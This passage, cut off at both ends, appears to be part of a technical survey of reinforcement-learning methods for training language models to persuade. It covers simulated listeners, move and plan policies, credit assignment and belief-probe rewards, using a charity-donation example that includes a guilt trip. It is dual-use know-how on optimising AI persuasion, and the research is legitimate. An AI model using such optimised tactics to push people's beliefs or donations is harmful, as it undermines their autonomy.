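Persuaders that practised on a mixture of listener types changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those that practised only on Bayesian listeners, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini. Practising on varied listeners therefore seems to help persuaders influence an unfamiliar model, but the experiment did not include people.

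A simulated listener also has to play the same person throughout a conversation. If it distrusts charities in the second turn but no longer shows this distrust by the fifth, the persuader gets a reward without having answered the objection. Zhou and colleagues found more basic lapses, such as a simulated customer that began by introducing itself as a customer service agent. One remedy is to store the listener's beliefs outside the text, as Moore and colleagues do.

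Describing a persona in the prompt is more common, but it has mixed results. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their own findings, some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Changing only the practice partner

Realism matters here only if it leads to a better trained model, and Suh and colleagues tested whether it does. They trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. The assistant helped with everyday requests in conversations of up to five exchanges. Two language models, given the user's goal, rated each finished conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their ratings was the reward.

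All four simulated users came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. For the simplest, Suh and colleagues prompted the model to play a user with a certain goal. Another began with a real user's opening message, and a third added a persona, such as an impatient user. For the fourth, they fine-tuned the model on the user messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

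They then compared the trained assistants with the untrained one. WildBench, in the table below, is a benchmark in which an assistant writes the next reply in a real conversation. The judges' scores are out of 100:

| Practice partner | Judges' score with that partner | Judges' score with the fine-tuned partner | Wins against untrained assistant on WildBench (%) | Wins with people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
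| Role-play prompt | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| With real opening message | 86.8 | 78.2 | 59.9 | not tested |
| With persona | 83.8 | 80.3 | 61.3 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 82.5 | 82.5 | 68.4 | 58.1 |

The last column comes from a study of 283 people who wanted help with a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person compared replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply each time. The assistant that had practised with the role-play prompt beat the untrained one 50.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). Training had raised its score with its practice partner from 68.5 to 88.5, but people did not notice any improvement. The assistant that had practised with the fine-tuned user beat the untrained one 58.1% of the time and the role-play one 57.3% of the time.

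The assistant trained with the harder, fine-tuned user also did about as well with the easy role-play user as the assistant trained with that user. It scored 88.7.

Prompting a larger model to play the user did not significantly improve the trained assistant, even with personas. Using a larger fine-tuned model did help. Assistants trained with fine-tuned users of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters won 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of WildBench comparisons against the untrained assistant. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger prompted model writes more fluently without becoming more typical of users, whereas a larger fine-tuned model captures more of what users do.

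The choice of simulated user made no significant difference to mathematics or coding on WildBench. It made the most difference to creative writing, where success depends more on responding to the user. In simulated conversations, the gap between the assistant trained with a role-played user and the one trained with the fine-tuned user widened with each turn. Persuasion depends on the listener's response at every turn, so it should be at least as sensitive to the choice of simulated user as creative writing is, though this experiment did not test persuasion.

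The results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, in which UserLM-8B, a model fine-tuned on similar data, had an index of only 62.0, well below the best prompted models. However, their simulated customers had to follow a detailed brief, which Zhou and colleagues think the small fine-tuned models could not do. Real users' requests for help may therefore be the wrong data for simulating customers, and presumably also for simulating people who resist a charity appeal. Designers would need transcripts of persuasion instead, such as the 1,017 donation conversations or the 56,283 conversations that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used for their reward model.

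Suh and colleagues also warn that a simulated user has to stay realistic as the policy changes. This matters particularly in persuasion because the policy may discover a tactic that no human persuader in the data used. The simulated user's reaction would be a guess, much like the estimated value of an untested reply in offline learning. The remedies they discuss include keeping simulated conversations short, starting them from real ones, and retraining the simulated user as the policy improves.

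### Whether feedback is scarce or plentiful

On one view, models get almost no practice at persuading people. They read enormous amounts of text about people, which teaches them to predict what people will do but not how to change it. Hiring enough people for them to practise on would be extremely expensive, and other AIs are a poor substitute. Even very advanced models might therefore remain poor at persuasion, unless general intelligence or better access to information makes up for the lack of practice.

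The opposite view, argued in 2021, is that persuasion is easy to train because conversations are short and feedback is plentiful. A company can ask people whether an explanation convinced them, but it needs an expert to find out whether the explanation was correct. Companies that train on customers' approval might produce persuasive systems without meaning to.

The prediction that models would be poor persuaders has not held up so far, at least in text. The ordinary AI replies in the Zurich study came from models with no special training for the forum, and posters credited them far more often than human replies. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that their models out-persuaded experts, mainly by supplying more information faster. The first view allows for this exception, so the finding does not show that practice is easy to get.

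The evidence on practice itself better supports the first view. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, role-play with a language model raised the reward but did not benefit people. Hindsight regeneration had a clear effect only on simulated users. Lewis and colleagues' negotiator beat its practice partner but narrowly lost to humans.

Some feedback on persuasion is easy to collect, as was argued in 2021, but that argument compared persuasion with explanations that only an expert can check, whereas a proof checker needs no expert. The easily collected feedback also measures approval, or agreement at the end of a chat, and does not show what the same person would have thought after a different message. Finding that out requires randomised conversations, with ratings taken before and after.

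Such data are too expensive to collect for every training step, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected enough to train a reward model. Designers could also use similar data to train a simulated listener for the policy to practise on.

Designers could test whether a listener trained this way produces a better persuader by comparing three persuaders: one untrained, one that had practised with a prompted listener, and one that had practised with a listener fine-tuned on real persuasion. Detecting differences of 2.32 points among them would take about 2,000 conversations with people, at a cost of roughly £3,600 for participants' time.

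## Choosing what the model learns to control: words, moves or plans

Once the policy has a listener, designers must decide which of the persuader's choices it should learn to make. The policy can choose every word. It can instead choose a *move*, such as asking a question, giving evidence or requesting a decision, that another model puts into words, or write a *plan* for the conversation that another model follows. DeepSeek-R1 chose every word of its solutions, and its training could use millions of attempts. In persuasion, each attempt takes more resources and has a noisier reward, so designers have more reason to limit what the policy explores.

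### One turn of the charity conversation

Suppose the participant has just written that charities waste money.

A policy that controls words writes eight complete replies from this point. A simulated listener continues each conversation to the end. GRPO then compares the donations and adjusts the probability of every token in the eight replies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{250}$ possible replies of 50 tokens. The search is feasible only because a language model already gives nearly all its probability to sensible replies. The policy may find a reply nobody had thought of, but its language can also drift from human usage, as it did when Lewis and colleagues trained both negotiators with reinforcement learning.

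A policy that controls moves picks each one from a list. It might estimate that the final donation will be 0.2 of the bonus if the policy asks what the participant has heard about the charity, 0.3 if it gives figures from the charity's accounts and 0.1 if it asks for money now. It chooses to give the figures, and a *frozen* language model, which training does not change, writes the message. With 27 moves and six turns, there are about 387 million possible sequences of moves, far fewer than the possible sequences of words. The messages stay fluent because the language model is frozen. However, the policy cannot learn a move that is missing from the list, and training does not improve how the language model presents the figures.

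A policy that controls plans writes an instruction in ordinary language, such as "Find out what kind of waste the participant has in mind, answer that concern from the accounts, and only then mention the bonus." A frozen model then writes the message with this instruction in its prompt. The policy can produce plans as varied as replies, and training it doesn't damage the fluency of the messages because the model that writes them is frozen. But the frozen model may not follow the plan, which makes it harder to tell whether the plan caused a good result.

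### Learning the words

*AI-Salesman* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write telemarketing replies. The model writes its reasoning and then a reply. Part of the reward depends on how close the reply is in meaning and length to an expert's reply at the same point. Another part depends on the probability the model assigns to the expert's reply after writing its reasoning. Without this second part, GPT-4's average rating of the finished system fell from 6.49 to 6.15 out of 10.

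The system also gets help choosing moves during a call from a classifier that identifies what the customer wants and software that fetches a matching template from a library based on successful past calls. The templates raised scores for handling objections by 11.9%, but slightly lowered scores for role-playing and deflecting idle chat, where the templates could sound formulaic.

The untrained model scored 5.46. GRPO alone raised its score to 6.49, but training it to imitate the experts before applying GRPO raised it to only 5.77. Zhang and colleagues think that imitation confined the model to patterns in a noisy dataset. But the GRPO reward still measures how close a reply is to the expert's, so a reply that would have worked better can receive a lower reward.

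Thirty sales professionals then played customers and chose between paired replies from different systems. They preferred AI-Salesman to the untrained model in 88.5% of comparisons and to a model trained only by imitation in 75.1%. Neither of those models used the template library, so this test does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the templates. The professionals judged persuasiveness and professionalism, but were not deciding whether to buy anything themselves.

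### Choosing from a list

*Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (2023) introduced a design in which a small trainable model predicts the next move and a large language model writes it. Later studies often use this design for comparison.

*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) applies a similar division to the donation task. At each turn, the policy estimates the value of 27 moves from a summary of the conversation and 81 numbers that estimate the listener's personality. The software then searches the messages that human persuaders wrote in the original experiment, and uses a language model to write a new one only if none fits well. Reusing these messages keeps the wording human, but they include promises to donate that a program cannot keep.

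The reward combines agreement, the size of the donation and a penalty for changes of mind. Three small models predict these from the dialogue, but they scored only 0.015 for agreement, 0.155 for donations and 0.063 for changes of mind, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The persuader generally received higher rewards with the personality estimate than without it, but the same three models calculated those rewards, and neither people nor a separate model judged the conversations. The simulated listener also made mistakes. In the published example, the persuader asks how much the listener would like to give, and the listener answers as if it were the fundraiser, suggesting $2 and explaining what the money would buy.

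*PersuaRL* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to choose which advice to give the writer, the model that produces the replies. Four expert modules analyse an insurance customer's message. One suggests a persuasion strategy, and the others identify the customer's intent, mood and key terms. The policy switches each module on or off, so it has only 16 options. GRPO samples eight selections per turn, and the writer produces a reply from each. The reward for each reply depends on strategy, intent, relevance, repetition and a judge's opinion. Training alternates between the policy and the writer, which learns from the selections that received the highest rewards.

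Annotators who knew the insurance field rated the persuasiveness of the replies from 1 to 5. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 2.13 before training, 2.46 after imitation and 4.36 with PersuaRL. When a language model rated overall quality, the improvement over imitation was smaller, from 3.48 to 3.95, and an untrained 70-billion-parameter model scored higher, at 4.16. Part of the gain may come from the modules' advice rather than from learning when to use it. A version with all four modules always on did worse than the full system, but Kirti and colleagues compared the two only on automatic measures, such as overlap with a reference reply.

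In both training and testing, the conversation continued with the recorded reply, whatever the model had written. Kirti and colleagues therefore describe each turn as a single-step decision. The model would get no extra reward for asking a question that set up a later argument.

In *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026), a persuader asks residents to leave their homes before a wildfire arrives. At each turn, a policy picks one of several personas, each based on how human operators had talked to a particular resident. The policy learned offline from recorded conversations, with a reward only at the end, which was 1 if the resident agreed to leave and 0 otherwise.

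With simulated residents, DiPS succeeded in 63% of conversations, compared with 81% for the same language model without personas. When people played the residents, DiPS did slightly better than the plain model, succeeding in 44 of 54 conversations to the plain model's 42. The researchers then made the simulated residents more demanding, and DiPS succeeded in 92% of conversations, compared with 88% for the plain model. Personas picked at random succeeded in 78%, and a persona meant for a different resident in 51%. The choice of persona clearly mattered in that simulation, but DiPS's lead of two conversations with people could easily be chance.

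The right move can also fail if the message lacks the specifics it needs. One resident, a driver stranded with elderly passengers, would leave only if someone sent a vehicle. Human operators in an earlier study had persuaded this character 27 times out of 29. The three automated systems together succeeded 9 times out of 18, and often failed because they sounded helpful without committing to anything definite. A move labelled "give evidence" could have the same problem, because the label does not specify which facts to include. Much of the effect may depend on those facts, since information has tended to change attitudes more than other rhetorical strategies.

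### Giving the move and its wording separate credit

A policy can also learn both levels at once. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, trained a model to write the name of a move and then a message that carries it out. From some points in a conversation, they restored the simulated listener's saved state, tried two moves with two wordings each, and continued all four versions to the end. Suppose these were the donations:

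| Move | First wording | Second wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give evidence | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ask a question | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The overall average is 0.3. If the policy had given evidence in the second wording, an ordinary update would compare 0.2 with 0.3 and make the whole message less likely, including the choice to give evidence, which was the better move. Ma and colleagues calculate two advantages instead. The move gets 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1, and the wording gets 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. (Their method uses a trained model's estimates as the baselines, where this example uses plain averages.)

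On the donation task, the share of 100 simulated conversations that ended with a firm promise to donate rose from 42% to 46%. It fell to 38% when a single estimate replaced the separate ones. These differences are small for 100 conversations. A language model decided whether each promise counted, and a promise is weak evidence of a donation.

Five graduate students also compared the trained model's conversations with those of three systems built on GPT-5.5, without knowing which system had produced which conversation. They found the trained model more persuasive than all three on the donation task, though less natural than plain GPT-5.5. The students only read the conversations and were not the people being persuaded.

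### Training a separate planner

*EPO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to plan for a larger one. Before each message, the planner reads the goal, the conversation and its own earlier strategies, then writes a new strategy in free text. The larger model writes the message and may ignore the strategy.

After each conversation, GPT-4o reads the transcript and the final score and marks the strategies that were critical to the goal. Those strategies get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The advantage of a strategy is the discounted sum of rewards from its turn onwards, divided by the largest such sum in the conversation. If the second and fifth of six strategies were critical, the six advantages are, in order, about 0.99, 1, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0. The first strategy gets nearly full credit because both critical ones came after it. No advantage is negative,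 so training never directly discourages a bad strategy.

Liu and colleagues tested the planner in SOTOPIA, a collection of simulated social situations in which each character has a private goal. GPT-4o rated from 0 to 10 how fully the characters reached their goals:

| System | Hard situations | All situations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 6.27 | 8.16 |
| GPT-4o with a policy that picks from a list of moves | 6.65 | 8.30 |
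| GPT-4o with the untrained planner | 6.50 | 8.11 |
| Planner trained on the final score only | 6.95 | 8.50 |
| Planner trained on critical strategies | 7.20 | 8.58 |
| The same, with further rounds of self-play | 7.78 | 8.84 |
| One small model trained to write both strategy and message | 6.81 | 7.56 |

In *self-play*, two characters with planners talk to each other, and their conversations become training data for the next round. Self-play added more than the reward for critical strategies did. Some of the difference in the last row probably comes from GPT-4o being the better writer, since it wrote the planner's messages while the small model had to write its own. This makes the row weaker evidence for separating the plan from the words.

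No people judged these results. GPT-4o played the characters, marked the critical strategies and gave the final scores, so the planner might have learned what appeals to GPT-4o in particular. The scores rose slightly, to 7.36 and 8.67, when another model marked the strategies. This reduces the worry, but GPT-4o still did the final scoring.

The main difficulty in applying these results to persuasion is that both characters normally had the planner. When only one of two GPT-4o characters had the trained planner, it reached its own goal less fully than its partner did, especially in competitive situations such as negotiations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the partner could detect the strategy in the conversation and exploit it. The high scores in the table therefore come from two assisted characters finding outcomes that suit both. A participant deciding whether to donate has no planner,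 so EPO's results do not show that its planner would help persuade that participant.

### Looking ahead without learning

A persuader can also plan without any training, by simulating what would happen after each possible move. Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, had ChatGPT propose moves for the donation task, write the messages, play the listener and estimate the chance of a donation. To get the estimate, they added a request for money to the simulated conversation and sampled the listener's answer several times. The search then decides which move to try next by comparing

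$$Q(s,a) + c\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{a'} N(s,a')}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average result of a move so far, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ sets how much to explore. Suppose that giving evidence has averaged 0.5 over nine tries and asking a question got 0.4 on its only try. With $c = 1$, their scores are 0.82 and 1.98, so the search tries the question again. In the end it uses the move that it has tried most.

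With five simulations, ChatGPT preferred the replies found by search to its ordinary replies 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. With 50 simulations this rose to 59%, but the search took 740 seconds, too long for a live chat. People who talked with the systems rated the search version more convincing than plain ChatGPT (4.38 against 4.10 out of 5) and less manipulative, based on 40 conversations with the search version and 35 with plain ChatGPT. Their stated probability of donating did not differ significantly (0.79 against 0.73). In Hong and colleagues' small test with people, a persuader that searched ahead collected less than one that only picked a strategy.

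Look-ahead leaves the model unchanged, so the persuader starts the next conversation with no more skill than before. It also runs simulations at every turn, whereas a trained policy does its extra computation during training and then replies immediately. But designers can give a look-ahead planner a new goal just by changing how it scores the endings. Both approaches depend on the simulated listener, and a longer search may only find more reliably what works on that listener. Searching through conversations has no equivalent of Lean, which can check a proof, so the result is still an estimate.

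Some methods fall in between. *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates whole conversations, raises the probability of the moves in the best one, and then simulates more, without training the language model. *Planning without Search* (2025) trains a critic on past conversations to describe the likely consequences of a strategy, so that a frozen language model can weigh its options without simulating conversations.

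Jin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Persuading across Diverse Domains*, used look-ahead to create training data. Their 13-billion-parameter model, PersuGPT, first learned from about 76,000 conversations written by GPT-4, in which the persuader notes the listener's intent and chooses a strategy before each reply. In the second stage, PersuGPT writes two candidate replies, and a trained user model continues the conversation with it from each. GPT-4 compares the two versions after every simulated turn, and the reward of the first reply is

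$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j I_j$$

where $I_j$ is 1 if its version is ahead after turn $j$ and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the reply with the higher reward more likely.

The weights $w_j$ get smaller with each turn because Jin and colleagues consider the early turns more important. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a reply that is ahead for the first two turns and behind for the last two scores 0.7, while the other reply scores 0.3. Training would favour the first reply, even though the second led to a conversation that ended better.

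ChatGPT preferred PersuGPT's replies to GPT-4's 60.4% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a similar model without the second stage. Three human annotators saw a smaller difference, rating PersuGPT's replies 4.35 out of 5 and the similar model's 4.22. They rated single replies, so their scores do not show whether looking ahead made whole conversations more persuasive.

### Whether the models learned to plan ahead

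A persuader with a long-range strategy will sometimes send a message that gains nothing at first because it makes a later one work better. Whether training can teach this depends on how far ahead the reward reaches:

| System | What the policy chooses | What the reward covers | Who judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Salesman | Words | Next reply | GPT-4; sales staff playing customers |
| PersuaRL | Expert modules | Next reply | Language model; annotators |
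| PersuGPT | Strategy and words | A few simulated turns | ChatGPT; annotators |
| Zeng and colleagues | One of 27 moves | Predicted agreement, donation and changes of mind | Reward predictors |
| DiPS | Persona | Agreement at the end | People playing residents |
| Ma and colleagues | Move and words | Promise at the end | Language model; annotators |
| EPO | Written strategy | Critical strategies, given the final score | GPT-4o |

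Rewarding only the next reply is the same as setting $\gamma$ to 0 in the equation for $Q$, which removes all later rewards. AI-Salesman and PersuaRL may have learned to write better replies, but their training did not reward them for preparing for later turns.

The systems with longer-range rewards could have learned to do so, but their results have simpler explanations. In Ma and colleagues' model, the share of moves that press for a donation rose from 25.8% to 33.6%. The model might have learned when to use these moves, or only that using more of them increases the reward. DiPS can switch personas mid-conversation, but each of its training conversations used one persona throughout. The DiPS study did not include a comparison with a version that picked the right persona at the start and kept it, so the system's success may come from recognising the type of resident.

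Researchers could test for timing by having the persuader use the same moves in a different order. If it persuades just as well, it has learned a good mix of moves but not when to use each one. To find out whether long-range rewards help, they could train two copies of a model with the same listener and the same amount of computing, reward one for each reply and the other for the final decision, and compare them on people making real decisions. None of these studies ran either test. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* does, however, let the policy's own messages shape the conversations it learns from, and it rewards the policy at every turn.

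## Dividing credit among the turns of a conversation

Suppose the persuader sends the charity participant six messages. The first asks what the participant has heard about the charity, and the second answers a worry about waste with figures from the accounts. The third tries to make the participant feel guilty. The participant objects, so the fourth apologises and answers the worry more fully. The last two explain how to donate and ask for a decision, and the participant gives 0.6 of the bonus.

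If the average donation in the group is 0.2, this conversation did well, and GRPO gives all six messages the same positive advantage. Training therefore makes the guilt trip more likely, along with the answers that probably led to the donation. When a conversation ends without a donation, training makes a good opening question in it less likely. Working out which turns caused the final result is called *credit assignment*.

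As with false starts in mathematics, these errors average out over enough attempts, but that can take many conversations. Suppose a good fourth message raises the average donation by 0.05 of the bonus, and donations have a standard deviation of 0.3. By the formula used earlier to compare two policies, detecting the effect takes about 570 conversations with the good message and 570 without it. A measurement taken right after the fourth message would leave out everything that happens later. If its standard deviation were 0.1, about 63 of each would be enough. Needing fewer conversations is the main attraction of a process reward, provided the measurement predicts what the listener eventually does.

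Process rewards are less necessary in mathematics because attempts take so little compute. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes the problem as harder in long interactions than in single answers.

With a simulated listener, designers can restart a conversation from the middle and try different messages, as Ma and colleagues did at some points. Doing this at every turn soon becomes impractical, because four alternatives at each of six turns would produce $4^6 = 4{,}096$ complete conversations from one opening. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of emotional support, points out that without such branching, conversations diverge from the first turn. The fifth messages in two conversations then respond to different situations, so comparing them directly is unfair.

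### Training on one turn at a time

Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, found it difficult to train a persuader directly on conversations of several rounds. They treated each message as a separate task instead, and rewarded it for the change in the listener's stated agreement that followed. The simulated listener rated both a claim $Q$ and its opposite $\neg Q$ from 0 to 4, which gave an agreement score between 0 and 1:

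$$S = 0.5 + \frac{s(Q) - s(\neg Q)}{8}$$

Rating both guards against a listener that agrees with everything. If it gives 3 to the claim and 3 to its opposite, $S$ stays at 0.5. The reward is the change in $S$ divided by the largest change possible in that direction:

$$r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}}{1 - S_{\text{before}}} & \text{if agreement rises or stays the same} \\[2ex] \dfrac{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{before}}} & \text{if it falls} \end{cases}$$

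Raising agreement from 0.5 to 0.75 gives a reward of 0.5, and so does raising it from 0.75 to 0.875, on the assumption that a listener who mostly agrees is harder to move further. With this scaling, a fall from 0.75 back to 0.5 gives a reward of −0.33, so the rise and fall together give 0.17 even though agreement ends where it began. This would be a problem only in a method that adds up rewards across turns.

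Han and colleagues also gave their 3-billion-parameter persuader a list of likely objections and a prediction of how strongly the listener held each one. The untrained persuader raised agreement by 11.8 points out of 100 over three turns, averaged across three listener models and three sets of topics. Reinforcement learning alone increased the gain to 14.6 points, and adding the predictions increased it to 17.5.

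The difference was much larger in long conversations. When Han and colleagues extended the test to ten turns, the persuader without predictions stopped gaining and even declined. It finished only about one point ahead of the untrained model, while the persuader with predictions kept gaining and finished 10.6 points ahead. Both had trained one turn at a time, so the gap came from better information about the listener. The persuader without predictions had also become more repetitive during training.

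Per-turn training is still short-sighted. For example, a question might leave agreement unchanged but allow the next message to raise it by 0.3, while a stock argument might raise it by 0.1 immediately and allow the next message to add 0.05. The question leads to twice as much gain over two turns (0.3 against 0.15), but a policy rewarded only for the next reply will choose the argument because only the argument raises agreement immediately.

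### Comparing finished conversations

Asking people or models to rate individual messages can cause the same problem. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, give the example of a seller who opens with too high a price, which looks bad by itself but may be part of a strategy that ends in a better sale. They therefore collected preferences only between finished conversations and trained a preference model to predict which of two conversations a judge would choose.

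One preference between two conversations still has to guide every turn in them. For this, Lang and colleagues define the value of sending message $y$ in state $x$ as

$$Q(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{finished conversation} \succ \pi') \mid x, y\big]$$

which is the chance that the judge will prefer the resulting conversation to one produced by a comparison policy $\pi'$. (The full definition also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model.) A second model learns to estimate this chance from the conversation so far, and the advantage of a message is roughly the change in the estimate. If the chance is 50% before the persuader answers the worry about waste and 65% afterwards, the answer gets an advantage of +0.15. If the guilt trip then lowers it to 55%, that message gets −0.10, even when the conversation ends well.

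During training, $\pi'$ is the current policy, so the standard rises as the policy improves. Lang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method converges to a policy that no other policy beats on average, once the penalty is included.

Lang and colleagues tested the practical version of conversation-level training on small models that played a teacher explaining a topic to a simulated student. Gemini Ultra preferred the resulting conversations to those of a teacher trained on single-turn ratings 95% of the time with 3-billion-parameter models and 72% of the time with 770-million-parameter models. The researchers also trained two teachers on turn ratings from a judge that saw how the conversation continued after each alternative. Conversation-level training still won about 63% of comparisons against the better of these two, according to a smaller judge. One reason they suggest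 is that such ratings go out of date. For example, a clarifying question becomes more useful once the policy has learned to use the answer.

Gemini Ultra also supplied the preferences used in training, so these results mainly show that the method learned those preferences. Applying the method to persuasion would be harder, because the listener has been through only one of the two conversations and cannot compare their effects. The method also relies on the second model's estimates, and Zhang and colleagues warn that errors in these estimates can build up over long conversations.

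### Scoring each message with hindsight

A judge can also divide up the credit directly. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, had GPT-4o read finished conversations from SOTOPIA, the collection of social situations also used to test EPO. It gave each message a score $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 for its contribution to the speaker's goal, and the reward was

$$r_t = G\,\alpha_t$$

where $G$ is the final score for reaching the goal. If the charity conversation had a final score of 9, and the judge gave 1 to the figures, 0.5 to the opening question and 0 to the guilt trip, their rewards would be 9, 4.5 and 0. A good message in a failed conversation earns less because $G$ is small.

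A reward model then learned to predict these scores from the conversation up to that message, and GRPO used its predictions to train a 7-billion-parameter policy one message at a time. This is still per-turn training, but the reward now includes an estimate of what a message leads to. Yu and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the final score, using the hardest situations and a scale from 0 to 10:

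| Reward for each message | Goal score |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 |
| The full final score | 5.61 |
| The full score for one message, 0 for the others | 6.64 |
| A share of the score, with shares adding up to 1 | 6.74 |
| A separate judgement of each message | 7.21 |
| The same, plus scores for building the relationship and gaining knowledge | 7.81 |

Giving every message the conversation's full score made the policy worse than imitation learning did. Ordinary GRPO on whole conversations might do better, because here a reward model had to predict the final score from an unfinished conversation.

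The trained policy outperformed imitation only when the judge had access to the whole conversation. It then scored 7.81, compared with 6.69 when the judge had access only to the conversation up to each message.

Human ratings improved less than the ratings given by GPT-4o. Replacing an earlier training method with separate judgements of each message raised GPT-4o's rating by 0.37 and the human rating by 0.39. Adding the relationship and knowledge scores raised GPT-4o's rating by a further 0.60 but the human rating by only 0.09.

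The scores are also still a model's estimates of what helped. Yu and colleagues found that different language models gave similar scores to the same messages, with correlations above 0.7. But Chen and colleagues' results suggest that models that agree may be making the same mistakes. To check a score, researchers would have to replay the conversation without that message and see whether the ending changed.

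### Balancing turn rewards with the final result

When a method uses both turn rewards and a final reward, one can outweigh the other. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, where they trained a sales agent for the Chinese company Meituan. Their turn reward came from simple rules about length, repetition and copying from standard scripts. The final reward depended on whether the customer intended to buy and whether the agent had broken any sales regulations.

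They calculated a separate advantage for each and rescaled both before adding them:

$$A_t = \frac{A_t^{\text{turn}} - \text{mean}(A^{\text{turn}})}{\text{std}(A^{\text{turn}})} + \frac{A_t^{\text{session}} - \text{mean}(A^{\text{session}})}{\text{std}(A^{\text{session}})}$$

Suppose the turn advantages have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the session advantages have a standard deviation of 2. If designers add the two and then divide the total by its standard deviation, a turn advantage of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.05. If they divide each by its own standard deviation before adding, it becomes 1, and turn advantages get the same weight as the final result.

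The agent converted 24.44% of simulated customers, compared with 22.88% for GRPO and 22.23% for the model before reinforcement learning. A version without separate rescaling still reached 24.13%, so most of the gain did not come from rescaling. Training on single turns lowered conversion much further, to 21.64%.

Yang and colleagues also credit their method with reducing repetition between turns to 2.7%, from 15.3% with GRPO. But the version without separate rescaling had even less repetition, at 1.7%, so something else in the set-up must have caused the improvement. A language model judged all the sales, though the simulated customers' buying rates closely matched real ones across 50 combinations of product and customer type (a correlation of 0.97). This is useful evidence about which customers buy, but it does not show that the simulator would correctly rank two sales agents.

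The turn rewards measure only style, so they cannot identify the message that persuaded a customer. Zhang and colleagues come closer with turn rewards that measure how far each reply moves a distressed user towards feeling supported. They calculate each turn's advantage as a weighted sum of two parts. The first compares the turn's immediate reward with those of all turns in the group. The second adds up the rewards from that turn to the end and compares the total with those of other conversations at the same turn number. The second part can credit a message for later progress, although the conversations it compares may have reached very different points.

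The combined advantage beat GRPO at every model size tested. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 68.9 on an emotional support benchmark before training, 73.6 after training with GRPO and 84.2 after training with the combined advantage. These scores are averages over three training runs, which few of the persuasion studies report.

### Reading the listener's belief after every message

A simulated listener can supply a reward for each turn without a separate judge. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) credits each message according to the user's next reaction. In *EIBench*, by Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), a simulated user updates two numbers after each reply, one for how upset it is and one for how willing it is to engage, and the reply is rewarded based on the changes. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with these rewards and a final reward improved from −22.4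 to +22.4 on their benchmark, where 0 means that the user was in the same state at the end of the conversation as at the start.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* applies the idea to persuasion with a method called PROBE-RPO. The listener is a frozen 14-billion-parameter model with a hidden profile that includes its reason for resisting. After each of the listener's replies, the software copies the conversation and adds a yes-or-no question to the copy. It records the probabilities that the listener gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word, then deletes the copy so that the question never influences the conversation.

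There are three such *probes*. They ask whether the persuader has understood the listener's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal than before. The listener's belief after turn $t$ is the average difference between the two probabilities, and the turn reward is half the change in belief:

$$B_t = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\big(p^{\text{yes}}_{t,k} - p^{\text{no}}_{t,k}\big) \qquad\qquad r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

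Belief runs from −1 to 1. Rewarding its level instead would credit each message with the progress made by earlier ones.

The final reward is +3 if the listener accepts, +1 if it accepts but still has to check something outside the conversation, −1 if it does not decide, and −3 if it refuses. A judge adds between −2 and +2 for the persuader's strategy. The advantage of turn $t$ in conversation $i$ is then

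$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \sum_{s=t}^{T_i}\big(\lambda r_{i,s} - m\big)$$

where $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage for the final reward, $T_i$ is the number of turns, $\lambda$ is the weight of the process reward (normally 0.5), and $m$ is the average weighted turn reward in the group. The sum runs from turn $t$ to the end, so a message gets credit for later changes in belief as well as the immediate one.

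In the charity conversation, suppose belief starts at −0.6 and the participant accepts. The other three conversations in the group end in another acceptance, a conditional acceptance and no decision. The judge adds nothing to any of them, and $m$ is 0.03. The outcome advantage is then 0.90:

| Message | Belief afterwards | Turn reward | Advantage with outcome only | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
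| 1. Opening question | −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
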